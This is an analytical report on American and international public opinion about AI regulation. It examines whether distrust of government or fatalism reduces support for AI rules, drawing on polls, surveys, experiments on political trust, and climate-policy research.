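Some pollsters asked people to weigh AI rules against a drawback or a competing goal. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, described in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), 80% said regulation should put protecting the public interest first, and 19% said it should put promoting innovation first. In a December 2025 Fox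 News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid advances meant to keep the United States ahead of countries such as China. About 1 in 10 said nobody should regulate AI.

These results are a weak test of Hetherington's argument that distrust lowers support when people expect to make a sacrifice. Slower development would mainly burden companies, and few respondents would expect to give anything up themselves. The phrase "independent safety standards" also doesn't mention the government, so a person who thinks federal officials are useless can support such standards without imagining one enforcing them. That may partly explain why the 86% is higher than any figure in the table's "All" column. Quinnipiac also found that 91% considered it important to establish "guardrails" for AI, but the word is so vague that almost anyone could agree.

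Some of the organizations behind these figures want a particular result. Navigator is a progressive project that advises on how to talk about issues. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favors regulation, collected favorable results in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026). It reports that 77% of voters say government should do more to regulate AI, close to USC's result, and that 76% prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". If the pollster used those words in the question, the only reason it gave respondents was for saying yes. The memo also includes a 2023 YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves.

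The sponsors' simpler questions got results similar to those of other polls, though. Navigator's 66% is slightly below Annenberg's 68%, and its gap between the parties is smaller. The evidence of broad public demand for AI rules would be much the same without any advocacy group's polls.

### The two views together

The table below shows Pew's February figures on confidence in government, Annenberg's February and March figures on demand for AI rules, and the share of people who could hold both views. The lowest possible overlap is the sum of the two shares minus 100, and the highest is the smaller of the two. The last column shows the overlap if the views were unrelated, which is the product of the two shares.

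| Group | Little or no confidence | "Too little" regulation | Possible overlap | Overlap if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 67% | 65% | 32–65% | 44% |
| Democrats | 74% | 77% | 51–74% | 57% |
| Republicans | 61% | 53% | 14–53% | 32% |

At least about half of Democrats must both want more AI regulation and doubt that the government can regulate AI well. Sampling error could move that minimum by several points, and Annenberg interviewed only citizens while Pew interviewed adults in general, but holding both views must be very common among Democrats. For Republicans, the range of possible overlap is too wide to say much.

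Doubt could reduce support for AI regulation even if many adults both doubt the government's ability to regulate AI and want more regulation. If 38% of all adults hold both views, then 57% of doubters want more regulation (38 out of 67), compared with 82% of everyone else (27 out of 33). If 50% hold both views, then 75% of doubters want more regulation, compared with 45% of everyone else. Both cases fit the published totals exactly, although support is much lower among doubters in the first case and higher in the second.

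Changes among Democrats provide a little more evidence that doubt does not reliably turn people against regulation. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose by 20 percentage points. If doubt reliably turned people against regulation and nothing else changed, the share wanting more regulation would have fallen by the same amount. Since 77% wanted more in early 2026, about 97% would have had to want more in 2024, which is hard to believe. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 58% of adults said government had not gone far enough. Democrats, including people who lean toward the party, make up about half of the adults in Pew's panel. If 97% of them had held that view, at most about a quarter of Republicans could have shared it, yet 53% of Republicans told Annenberg in early 2026 that government had done too little.

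This makes a large negative effect unlikely, but other changes in the same period could easily have hidden a small one. AI became more powerful, and Trump opposed slowing its development, which probably increased demand for rules among Democrats while reducing their confidence. Without those changes, growing doubt might have lowered their support somewhat.

Some Democrats may have used Annenberg's question to express their opinion of Trump, since saying that "the government has done too little" criticizes the people in charge. If many did, the gap between the parties should be smaller on questions that ask only about more or stricter regulation. The gap was 22 points in Annenberg's summer survey, 19 in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and 13 in Navigator's. Dislike of Trump may therefore explain some of the Democrats' answers. But a large majority of Democrats want more regulation however the question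 is worded, and so do most Republicans, whose support cannot be explained by dislike of Trump.

### Whether people think a law could control AI

Pollsters often ask whether people worry about AI and whether government should act. They rarely ask directly whether a law could stop or control AI, and none of the polls described here did. So there is no good estimate of how many Americans believe that no law could.

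Several poll questions are related to public doubt that government can regulate AI, but don't measure it directly. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for government to ensure that AI stays under human control, but a person can want this and still think it is impossible. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of registered voters worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity, but someone with that worry may still think a good law would prevent it.

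Quinnipiac offered people four views of what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 30% wanted companies to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down. A convinced fatalist would have little reason to choose either answer, so these results are evidence that fatalism is not the usual view. The evidence is weak because a fatalist might still choose the answer they would like best if it were possible.

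Navigator gave people a list of possible regulators and asked which they trusted most. Only 17% trusted none of them, compared with the 67% in Pew's survey who doubted the US government. Apparently, many people who doubt the government can imagine someone else regulating AI. Even the 17% are not necessarily fatalists, since they could reject every regulator on the list and still think a better one is possible.

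It is hard to tell from a short interview answer whether someone is a fatalist. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expected self-driving trucks to take over the local highway, told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", and added that AI was "going to evolve". The first remark is about a lack of personal influence, and most people could truthfully say the same about interest rates. The second sounds more fatalistic, but Theusch did not say whether Congress could make a difference.

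A pollster could better distinguish fatalism from other doubts by asking people to suppose that Congress had passed a testing rule and that a capable agency was enforcing it against every large AI company, and then asking how much this would reduce the danger. People who doubt only government's competence or will could answer "a lot", because the question assumes the government has both. Those who answered "not at all" would include the fatalists and people who see no danger to reduce. Asking how serious they think the danger is would separate the two groups.

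## Whether people who distrust government support AI rules less

Some academic surveys asked the same people about both government and AI rules, so they can show whether those who doubt government also oppose the rules, which separate polls cannot. In these surveys, people who distrust government support AI rules about as much as other people do, and on one measure more. But in one American survey, among people who trusted AI companies equally, those with more confidence in government supported AI rules more. Much of that link seems to come from the belief that governments can enforce their rules.

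### A survey in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report the largest of these surveys in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults online, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States.

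The researchers then used a regression to estimate how support differs between people who are alike on the other characteristics analyzed, such as age, education, income, ideology and country. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Comparison | Difference in support (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High instead of low trust in national government | +0.12 | −0.03 to +0.28 |
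| Neutral instead of low trust in national government | −0.07 | −0.20 to +0.07 |
| High instead of low trust in technology companies | +0.13 | −0.02 to +0.29 |
| Sees AI as a risk instead of an opportunity | +0.63 | +0.49 to +0.78 |
| Sees AI as neither, instead of an opportunity | −0.21 | −0.35 to −0.07 |
| Answered three factual questions about AI correctly | +0.26 | +0.16 to +0.35 |

People with high trust in their government were 0.12 points more supportive than people with low trust, a gap that could be due to chance. The top of the interval, 0.28 points, is less than half the gap between people who see AI as a risk and people who see it as an opportunity. Education mattered about as much as perceived risk. People with the most schooling were 0.66 points more supportive than people with the least. If distrust of government strongly reduced support for AI rules, the effect should have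 shown up in a survey this large.

The question was easy for distrustful people to support, though, because it did not mention any cost or specify who would do the regulating. They could have been picturing an industry body. When respondents later chose between proposals, those who trusted government more leaned more toward government as the regulator.

The estimate is also an average over seven countries with very different governments, and a link in one country could cancel an opposite link in another. Careless answers may have made the estimate less reliable, since about 39% of respondents, and 43% of Americans, failed a check on whether they read a question to the end. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is best treated as exploratory.

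An earlier American survey also found no link with trust, but it measured a different outcome, support for developing AI. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports the survey, which asked 2,000 adults in June 2018 how much confidence they had in various institutions to develop AI and to manage it in the public's interest. Only 26% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI, compared with 41% for technology companies. Confidence in government, whether to develop AI or to manage it, did not predict support for developing AI. On a scale from −2 to 2, the estimates were −0.01 and 0.02, each with a standard error of 0.03.

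This somewhat surprised the researchers, because people who distrust regulators tend to be more hostile to genetically modified food and nanotechnology. They concluded that distrust of institutions does not necessarily predict opposition to AI development. This finding is about support for developing AI, and a person can easily support that while wanting strict rules. But it does suggest that in 2018 distrust of government was not increasing demand for rules by turning people against AI. Few people had thought much about AI at the time, so the same analysis might give a different result now.

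### An American survey that found a link

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reached a different result, using a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. Respondents rated their support for slowing AI development through public campaigns and government regulation, and for banning AI smarter than humans, the data centers needed to train it, and sentient AI. On 7-point scales, support averaged 4.79 for slowing AI and 4.71 for the bans.

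The researchers measured trust in government by averaging answers to three questions: how much people trusted governments as part of the wider system around AI, whether governments have the power to regulate AI development, and whether they have the power to enforce such regulation effectively. Most of the index therefore measures something close to belief in governments' competence.

Trust in governments averaged 3.09 out of 7, while agreement that governments could enforce AI rules averaged 4.79. Many Americans apparently thought governments could control AI but did not trust them. The published mean and standard deviation for the yes-or-no question about power imply that about 52% answered yes, 24% answered no and 24% were not sure. The share who answered no is a rough guide to how many people thought no law could control AI, but the survey is from 2023 and some respondents may have taken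 "power" to mean legal authority.

The next table shows how support changes as trust in government rises. The unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much answers vary. A figure of +0.23 means people one SD higher in trust were 0.23 SD higher in support.

| What the researchers held constant | Slowing AI, full index | Bans, full index | Slowing AI, trust question only | Bans, trust question only |
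|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| Demographics, ideology, exposure to AI, trust in companies and in AI | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| All of these and perceived risk | +0.16 | +0.12 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust government favor regulation. But in the top row, people who trusted government were no more supportive than anyone else on the full index, and were less supportive on the trust question alone. A politician who only wants to know whether distrustful voters will back a slowdown should therefore look at the top row, where the answer is yes.

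### Why the answer changes

People who trust government also tend to trust AI companies, and people who trust AI companies tend to oppose slowing AI down. In the raw data, the two tendencies cancel out. An invented example with 200 people shows how this can happen. Each cell shows the average support for slowing AI on a 7-point scale.

| | Trusts companies | Distrusts companies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
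| Trusts government | 4 (75 people) | 6 (25 people) | 4.5 |
| Distrusts government | 3 (25 people) | 5 (75 people) | 4.5 |

In each column, people who trust government are one point more supportive than people who don't. But both rows have the same average because most people who trust government also trust companies, which lowers support by two points.

The published correlations allow the same calculation for the real survey. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two answers go together. Call the correlation between trust in government and support *a*, the one between trust in companies and support *b*, and the one between the two kinds of trust *c*. With trust in companies held constant, the link between trust in government and support, in SDs, is:

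(*a* − *bc*) / (1 − *c*²)

For slowing AI, *a* is −0.05, *b* is −0.41 and *c* is 0.50. The result is (−0.05 + 0.41 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.25), or about +0.21. Also holding trust in AI itself constant raises the result to 0.23, which matches the published figure. Age, gender, income and the other background characteristics therefore explain almost none of the change.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, the same adjustment makes little difference. *a* is 0.06, *b* is 0.04 and *c* is 0.44, so the result is 0.05. The two kinds of trust went together about as closely as in the American survey, but people who trusted technology companies were no less likely to say that AI requires regulation. The results probably differ because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who likes AI companies can agree that AI needs some rules and still oppose slowing or banning the companies' main product, because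 that would hurt the companies.

Support for the tougher measures seems to depend on whether people trust government more than they trust companies. In the regression without perceived risk, one SD more trust in government is associated with 0.23 SD more support for slowing AI, and one SD more trust in companies with 0.27 SD less. Zhang and Dafoe cite a similar result. Pitlik and Kouba (2015) followed up Aghion and colleagues' research with more extensive survey data and found that people prefer government regulation if they trust government more than they trust major companies.

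If these figures describe causal effects, a scandal at an AI regulator that lowered trust in government by one SD and affected nothing else would reduce support for slowing AI by 0.23 SD. If the scandal also involved a company bribing officials, and trust in companies fell by the same amount, support would hardly change (−0.23 + 0.27 = +0.04). A general loss of trust in powerful institutions, which is closer to what American polls show, would therefore have little effect on support.

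### Trust and the belief in enforcement

When Bullock and colleagues leave the two questions about power out of their index, the link falls from 0.23 to 0.09 for slowing AI and from 0.20 to 0.09 for bans, with trust in companies and in AI held constant. This suggests that what people think governments can do matters more than whether people trust governments. The researchers warn that their index may measure belief in government's competence to enforce AI rules better than it measures general trust.

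Even the larger link is modest. One SD of support for slowing AI is 1.56 points, so 0.23 SD is about 0.36 points. A person one SD below average on the index, but average in other respects, would score about 4.4 instead of 4.8. A person two SDs below would score about 4.1, which is still not opposition.

The positive figure for the trust question depends on which other attitudes the researchers hold constant. Holding only trust in companies constant moves it from −0.28 to zero, and it becomes positive only when they also hold trust in AI constant. But trust in AI may depend on trust in government, because people who believe officials would keep dangerous products off the market have less reason to fear a chatbot. These people might then see less need for new rules, and holding trust in AI constant leaves out that effect.

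Perceived risk raises a similar problem. Adding it to the regression reduces the link between confidence in government and support for slowing AI from 0.23 to 0.16, because among people with the same levels of trust in companies and in AI, those with more confidence in government saw AI as slightly riskier. Worried people may hope that government will protect them, or confidence in government may make it easier to face the danger, as Witte's model of fear would predict. In the second case, perceived risk should be left out of the regression, and 0.23 is the better estimate.

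### Why the link looks stronger for climate policy

European research on climate policy finds a more consistent link between political trust and support for policy, even without holding trust in companies constant. Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action* summarizes a 2019 study of 23 European countries by Malcolm Fairbrother, Ingemar Johansson Sevä and Joakim Kulin. Most people believed in climate change, but distrust of politicians kept many from supporting higher taxes on fossil fuels. Fairbrother called this distrust a more serious barrier to climate action than climate change denial.

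The link between trust and support depends on the policy. *Who do you trust?* (Kulin and Johansson Sevä, 2020) used a 2016 survey of 23 countries to compare support for fossil fuel taxes, subsidies for renewable energy and a ban on the least efficient household appliances. It separated trust in parliament, parties and politicians, who make policy, from trust in the courts and police, who enforce it. Support for the taxes was linked much more strongly to trust in the policymakers than to trust in the enforcers. For the ban, both links were small. For the subsidies, only the link with trust in the enforcers was significant.

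One explanation is that drivers notice a fuel tax every time they fill up, while few people think about what a ban or subsidy will cost them. Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2025) tested this in *How do Europeans want to fight climate change?*, a survey of 6,119 people in Sweden, Spain, Germany and Poland about 16 climate policies. For many of the policies, they randomly chose whether a respondent read a version that mentioned or implied a cost, for example that efficiency standards would raise the price of a product.

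Trust in politicians made little difference to support when the question did not mention a cost. Mentioning one lowered average support by about a third of a point on a 7-point scale, with a clear drop among people with low trust and only a slight one among people with high trust. People already expect fossil fuel taxes to cost them money, so for those the researchers offered cuts to other taxes in return. The gap in support between trusting and distrustful people then narrowed.

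This fits Hetherington's argument that trust matters when people expect to make a sacrifice, and it probably explains much of the difference between climate taxes and AI rules. The AI survey questions did not involve paying for anything, so they resemble the climate questions without a cost, where trust hardly mattered. If opponents of a testing rule convinced people that it would make AI services more expensive, distrustful people would probably turn against it first. But opponents might struggle to convince people of this. Mentioning costs had little or no effect on support for making farmers leave land uncultivated, and Fairbrother and colleagues suggest that people may have expected producers to pay. Many would presumably likewise expect AI companies to pay for safety tests.

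Cost cannot fully explain the link between trust and support, because trust in courts and police was also associated with support for subsidies, which have no obvious cost for the individual. Kulin and Johansson Sevä also found that people who worried about climate change supported climate policies much more than those who did not in countries with high trust in courts and police, but hardly more in countries with low trust. This might matter for AI because it suggests that worried people may not demand action if they expect nobody to enforce the law, although the comparison involves only 23 countries, which differ in many other ways.

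There is little sign that Americans who distrust government support AI rules less. Confidence in government is low in the United States, yet the Americans most pessimistic about AI were the most likely to tell Annenberg that they wanted more regulation.

### Cause and effect

All of these surveys measured trust at a single time, so they cannot show how support for AI rules would change if trust changed. Support for AI rules may also affect trust. People who badly want AI rules and see Congress pass none have good reason to lose confidence in government. That would add supporters of AI rules to the distrustful group, and could hide a real tendency for distrust to reduce support. On the other hand, people who want AI slowed down may convince themselves that governments can do it, which would inflate the link that Bullock and colleagues found with their index.

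The party in power also makes these results harder to interpret. Bullock and colleagues' survey took place under President Biden, when Democrats had more reason to trust the federal government. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey took place under President Trump, when Republicans had more reason to trust it. Because Republicans are less keen on AI regulation, Americans in that survey who trusted the government might have been less supportive of regulation overall, even if trust makes people in either party more supportive. Both regressions controlled for ideology, but neither controlled for party.

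When Fairbrother and colleagues surveyed people in four countries in 2021, Poland's governing party was criticizing European climate policies, and Poles who trusted politicians were less supportive of some of those policies. In the other three countries, where leaders generally spoke well of climate action, people who trusted politicians were usually more supportive. Trust may partly be a willingness to follow whoever is in charge. If so, its effect on support for AI rules would depend on whether the president wanted them.

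A general attitude could also explain both answers. Some people tend to think well of institutions, and some tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. All three statements about bans in the 2023 survey supported them, so a habit of agreeing would raise a person's scores on both bans and government's power to enforce rules. Bullock and colleagues checked whether a single factor explained most of the variation in their main measures. It explained 37%, which is reassuring, but they acknowledge that this does not rule out the problem.

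A survey that followed the same people through a change of president could show whether their support for AI rules changes when their trust in government does. But a new president would change the parties' positions on AI as well as people's trust. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers have to change it themselves in a randomly chosen group and see whether support changes too.

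## Experiments that change trust in government or the sense of control

When researchers show a message to a randomly chosen half of their participants, the two halves should otherwise be alike, including in party and ideology, so any later difference in support for a policy comes from the message or from chance. Most experiments that change trust in government have looked at redistribution, taxes and spending that shift money from richer people to poorer ones. They have mostly found that changing trust hardly changes support. Experiments on AI are rarer. In the most relevant one, a message that made Americans feel less in control of their lives also made more of them want AI development stopped.

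### What the message has to change

Random assignment can show that a message had an effect, but not how it produced that effect. Suppose half the participants read that a federal agency approved an AI model based on faked safety tests. They would probably think the agency less competent, but they might also become angrier at the company and more afraid of AI, which would make a testing rule more attractive. If these effects canceled out, support for the rule would stay the same, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the agency's competence does not matter to people.

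So the message has to change trust, or belief in competence, without changing what people think of the problem or the policy. If it does, the calculation is simple:

effect of trust on support = change in support / change in trust

For example, if an article raises trust by 0.5 SD and this raises support by 0.05 SD, the true effect of a one-SD rise in trust is 0.1 SD of support. But if the article also raises support by 0.1 SD in some other way, the total rise in support is 0.15 SD, and dividing that by 0.5 gives 0.3, three times the true effect. The error is larger when a message barely changes trust, because researchers then divide by a smaller number.

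In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2013) gave Americans information about income inequality. The share who called inequality a very serious problem rose by 10 percentage points, but the share who trusted the government fell by 3 points. Some participants apparently blamed politicians for letting inequality grow. Greater concern should raise support for redistribution and lower trust might reduce it, so we cannot separate the two effects from the small overall changes in policy views.

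### Raising and lowering trust

Peyton used information about political corruption to change Americans' trust in government. In three experiments, the information raised trust by a large amount, but its effects on support for redistribution were negligible and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Two such experiments, with 643 and 1,324 participants, used newspaper opinion pieces about corruption, which shifted trust by more than the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

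Peyton compared the results with two placebo experiments, which used messages that resembled the real ones but should not affect political trust, such as an article about corruption in professional football. Such an article may annoy readers just as much, so it shows the effect of reading about corruption when politicians are not involved. The effects on support for redistribution were about the same in the placebo experiments as in the real ones, so trust can explain little of them.

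Devine ran four experiments with nearly 7,000 people in the United Kingdom between 2020 and 2022. Some participants read a scientist's account of working with the government, which praised its competence, good intentions and integrity. Others read almost the same account with criticism in place of the praise, and a comparison group read about working in a bookshop. Devine then asked participants about trust in the government and about spending on pensions, health care and welfare for the unemployed.

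The scientist's account shifted trust by about a third of the gap in trust between Labour and Conservative voters. It shifted spending preferences by at most 7–10% of the gap in those preferences between the same voters, and this effect could be due to chance. If the effect grows in proportion to the change in trust, a shift in trust as large as the whole party gap would move spending preferences by perhaps 20–30% of the party gap in spending preferences. The experiments are therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one.

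Two of Devine's experiments also tested Hetherington's argument that trust matters when a policy requires a sacrifice. Devine asked half the participants whether they wanted more spending if it meant higher taxes. Trust made no clear difference to their answers either. Fairbrother and colleagues' climate survey seemed to support the argument, but it measured trust without changing it, so something else about distrustful people could explain why costs put them off.

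Devine's other two experiments tested whether trust matters more when people have the issue in mind, using a version that praised the government's handling of public money. Spending preferences did not change, but the test is weak because this version raised trust very little.

Reading a short text may also affect people differently than losing faith in government over many years. To study slower changes, Devine used a Swiss survey that followed about 12,600 people between 1999 and 2018. When a person's confidence in the federal government rose or fell, their views on social spending and on taxes for high earners hardly changed, even in later years. People who were generally more trusting did favor social spending slightly more, but the most and least trusting differed by only about 0.1 points on a three-point scale.

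A researcher who surveyed people only once would find that small link and might conclude that building trust raises support. Devine suggests that people form both attitudes early in life, or that both reflect something stable such as personality. The Swiss data contain one hint in favor of the older theory. Higher trust went with more support for redistribution among right-wing people, who give up a principle when they support it, and with less support among left-wing people.

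### The experiment that found an effect

Kuziemko and colleagues also ran an experiment meant only to lower trust in government. They first asked roughly 150 people to explain how much they trusted the government, and people most often complained that politicians enrich themselves and their donors. The researchers turned these complaints into survey questions on topics such as lobbyists and the bailout of Wall Street banks. They also showed participants a ranking that put the United States in the bottom quarter of rich countries for government transparency.

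The experiment had 899 participants. In the comparison group, 12.5% trusted the government. The hostile questions cut that share by 5.8 percentage points but did not change how serious people thought poverty was. The next table shows the effects on policy views, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The first four rows use a scale from 0 to 4. The estate tax is a tax on the wealth people leave when they die.

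| Outcome | Comparison group | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for aid to the poor | 2.68 | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.02 |
| Support for food stamps | 2.45 | −0.15 | −0.28 to −0.02 |
| Support for public housing | 2.58 | −0.16 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Support for the minimum wage | 2.67 | 0.00 | −0.18 to +0.17 |
| Wants a higher estate tax | 20.4% | −0.2 points | −5.4 to +5.0 points |
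| Would ask a senator for a higher estate tax | 17.4% | −6.0 points | −10.6 to −1.4 points |

Support fell for all three kinds of aid but not for the minimum wage. Kuziemko and colleagues point out that employers pay the minimum wage directly, so the government never handles the money. If that explains the difference, distrust might also do less to reduce support for AI safety rules, which put their costs on companies too. But the interval for the minimum wage is wide enough to include a fall as large as the one for housing, so the experiment does not establish that distrust affects support for the two policies differently.

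In the estate tax rows, support for a higher tax stayed the same, but the share of people willing to email a senator about it fell by about a third. This fits the expected-value example for AI rules, in which doubters keep their opinion but no longer think campaigning is worth the effort. It is only one of many results the researchers tested, and they had to take people's word about the emails. Still, the near-zero effects that Peyton and Devine found are on support, so they leave open whether distrust keeps supporters from acting.

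The three sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. In Kuziemko and colleagues' experiment, distrust lowered support for aid by 12–13% of the gap between liberals and conservatives. Devine's largest estimates were 7–10% of a party gap. The gaps are not strictly comparable, but both effects are small. The main difference is that only the American effect, from Kuziemko and colleagues, is statistically significant.

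The messages also differed. Devine notes that Kuziemko and colleagues had people respond to a set of negative statements about government. Thinking about the bank bailout could turn someone against government handouts in general, regardless of whom they trust to run them. If so, their experiment overstates the effect of trust. Trust in government probably has little effect on support for redistribution, though a small effect on support for aid to the poor is plausible.

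Kuziemko and colleagues had more success when they showed people how a policy helps. Participants drew up a minimum monthly budget for a family like their own, then saw how it compared with the minimum wage and how much food stamps would add. Support for both policies rose by about 0.3 points, roughly twice as much as distrust had lowered support for food stamps. The budget exercise without the policy information had weaker effects, so sympathy alone does not explain the rise. Trust in government did not increase. Apparently, seeing how a policy helps can lead people to support it without trusting government more.

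### Collusion and waste

Most of these messages were about honesty, or mixed honesty with competence. *Political Trust and Redistribution* (Kishishita and Matsumoto, 2024) came closer to separating the two, in a Japanese trial planned around two complaints. One was that politicians collude with the rich, which is a matter of integrity. The other was that government wastes money, which is at least partly a matter of competence.

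Half of the roughly 2,000 participants guessed what share of political parties' revenue comes from donations, and the other half guessed what share of government spending has been flagged as waste. The researchers then told some people in each half the true figure, which was 15% for donations and 14% for waste. They planned to analyze only people who had guessed too high, for whom the true figure was good news about government.

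Matsumoto and Kishishita report in *Political Trust and Preferences for Redistribution* that greater trust that the government spends efficiently had no effect on people's preferences about income tax. Greater trust that the rich have limited influence made supporters of the governing parties less keen on progressive taxation, which takes a larger share of higher incomes. This is the opposite of what Hetherington's theory would predict, but the researchers had foreseen the possibility. People who think the rich have rigged the tax system have a reason to tax them more, and they lose part of that reason when they learn that the rich have less influence than they thought.

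The effect appeared in only one political group, so it could be a fluke, but it appeared again in a second experiment. Kishishita and Matsumoto (2025), in *Political Trust and Preferences for Government Policies*, planned the second experiment for about 1,500 people. They used a conjoint design, in which participants chose between imaginary candidates whose policies varied at random.

Something similar could happen with AI. A voter who thinks AI companies have bought Congress may want strict rules partly for that reason. Evidence that the companies have little influence might reduce demand for new rules, because the existing ones would look more acceptable. The result on waste is harder to apply to AI, because learning that only 14% of spending is wasteful may improve someone's opinion of government accountants but gives them little reason to think officials could judge a safety test.

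### Deceptive campaigns and the sense of control

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) studied how Americans react when they learn how political campaigns use AI. Its June 2024 experiment divided 1,985 people into four groups. One group read about deceptive uses, such as fake videos and the impersonation of candidates. Another read about campaigns using AI for internal work, a third read about campaigns using it to reach voters, and the last read nothing.

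People who read about deception were more worried and felt less control over their own lives. Among them, 38% agreed that powerful AI should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being", compared with 29% of people who read nothing. With about 500 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from 3 to 15 points.

A second experiment, with 4,451 people, attributed the deception to one of the two main parties. Democrats became more supportive of a halt whichever party was blamed. Before any message, Republicans were more supportive of a halt than Democrats (39% to 28%), although the researchers did not try to make this sample representative. Neither party became less popular for deceiving voters, so people apparently directed their disapproval at the technology.

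The message about deception increased support for a halt, whereas it should have reduced support if feeling powerless made people give up on controlling AI. But the experiment cannot show that a weaker sense of control caused the increase, because the message also made people more worried and more convinced that campaigns were breaking the rules. Feeling little control over one's own life also differs from thinking that nobody can control AI. A person who cannot tell a real video from a fake may want government to step in for that reason. The message did not suggest that a law would fail, unlike the fatalistic messages that researchers have tested on climate change.

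Trust and the sense of control can also move in opposite directions. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed people in the United Kingdom descriptions of AI handling taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. When a description stressed efficiency, people trusted the government more but felt less in control. When it stressed that officials could not easily understand, reverse or challenge the AI's decisions, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. The experiment was about government's own use of AI, so it does not show how either feeling affects support for rules on companies. But it does mean that a message designed to raise confidence in a regulator could also make citizens feel more powerless.

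### From redistribution to AI safety rules

If distrust lowers support for policies, the effect should be easy to see with redistribution, because many taxpayers pay for benefits that go to other people. If changing trust makes little difference there, it should make even less difference to support for a testing rule that AI companies pay for. The near-zero effects also fit the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg. People with more trust in their government more strongly preferred government to private bodies as the regulator, but they were not clearly more likely to say that AI requires regulation.

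Distrust may even push people toward rules on companies. Kuziemko and colleagues cite a 2013 study by the economists Sapienza and Zingales in which people preferred to reduce fuel use through efficiency standards for cars rather than a gasoline tax whose revenue the government would return to the public. A major reason was that they did not believe they would get their money back. Similarly, a distrustful voter might prefer safety tests to a tax on AI companies, even if the government promised to use the revenue to compensate the public for any harm.

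But safety rules need more expertise than redistribution does, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Paying pensions is routine work, and an inspector can enforce a minimum wage by checking payslips against the legal rate. Deciding whether an AI model could help someone attack a power grid takes specialists, and people who think officials are honest can still doubt that they could do it. Messages about corruption don't address that doubt. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, the belief that governments can enforce AI rules accounted for much of the link between confidence in government and support for those rules, so perceived competence may matter even if general trust does not.

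No published experiment seems to change people's belief in an AI regulator's competence and then measure their support for AI rules. The nearest research concerns other regulators. *What drives trust in regulatory agencies?* describes an experiment with 752 politicians, officials, lobbyists and other decision-makers in six countries. They trusted an agency more if it performed well, and it made no difference whether the agency was national or European. So a description of an agency's performance can change trust in it, at least among people who deal with regulators. The experiment did not measure support for the agency's rules.

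An experiment on AI could describe the same testing rule to everyone and vary only the agency's record in an unrelated field, such as finding faults in aircraft software. That should change belief in the agency's competence without making AI seem more dangerous or AI companies less honest, and researchers could check this by asking participants about both. They would also need to offer participants a chance to write to a senator, since measuring only support could miss an effect like the one Kuziemko and colleagues found on petitions.

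## What research on climate fatalism found

Researchers have studied fatalism about climate change far more than fatalism about AI, and the two problems have much in common. Climate change is a large danger that builds up slowly, one person can do little about it, and most remedies depend on governments that many people expect to fail. People have also argued for years about whether talk of doom makes the public give up. Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action* recounts that David Wallace-Wells's 2019 book *The Uninhabitable Earth* described terrifying suffering to come, while the climate scientist Michael Mann warned that "doomerism" demoralizes people into inaction. *I have no future*, a comment in an academic journal, also calls doomism dangerous because the despair it produces undermines action.

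This argument often confuses warnings that "this will be terrible", which might frighten people into acting, with claims that "nothing will stop it", which give them no reason to act. Most experiments have tested frightening messages, so there is much less evidence about messages of futility, which are closer to AI fatalism.

### Doubters and fatalists

Climate surveys suggest that people who doubt governments greatly outnumber fatalists. In a survey of about 600 young Italian doctors and students, reported in *Perspectives on climate action and the changing burden of infectious diseases*, 88% did not think governments were taking adequate action on climate change. Only about one in eight thought there was nothing left to do, so at least three-quarters doubted governments without being fatalists. About nine in ten also said they were willing to promote climate action among the general public,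 which suggests that their low opinion of governments had not made them give up. Young doctors are not typical of the public, though, and people who say they are willing to act may not do so.

*Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* used a broader sample, people in England aged 50 and over, and sorted them into five groups by their answers. The group it labels "risk-aware but fatalistic" made up 11%, about twice the size of the group that dismissed the risk (6%).

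Americans are gloomier about whether countries will act. In a survey of 3,524 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that only about a quarter expected the United States and other countries to do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change. Among Democrats, the share expecting them to fall short rose from 51% to 69% in four years. The climate did not change much in that time, but the Trump administration took office, withdrew from climate agreements and weakened limits on power plant emissions. Much of this pessimism is therefore probably about whether governments will act, rather than whether they can. Democrats' confidence in government on AI fell in a similar way.

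### A gloomy introduction to a climate law

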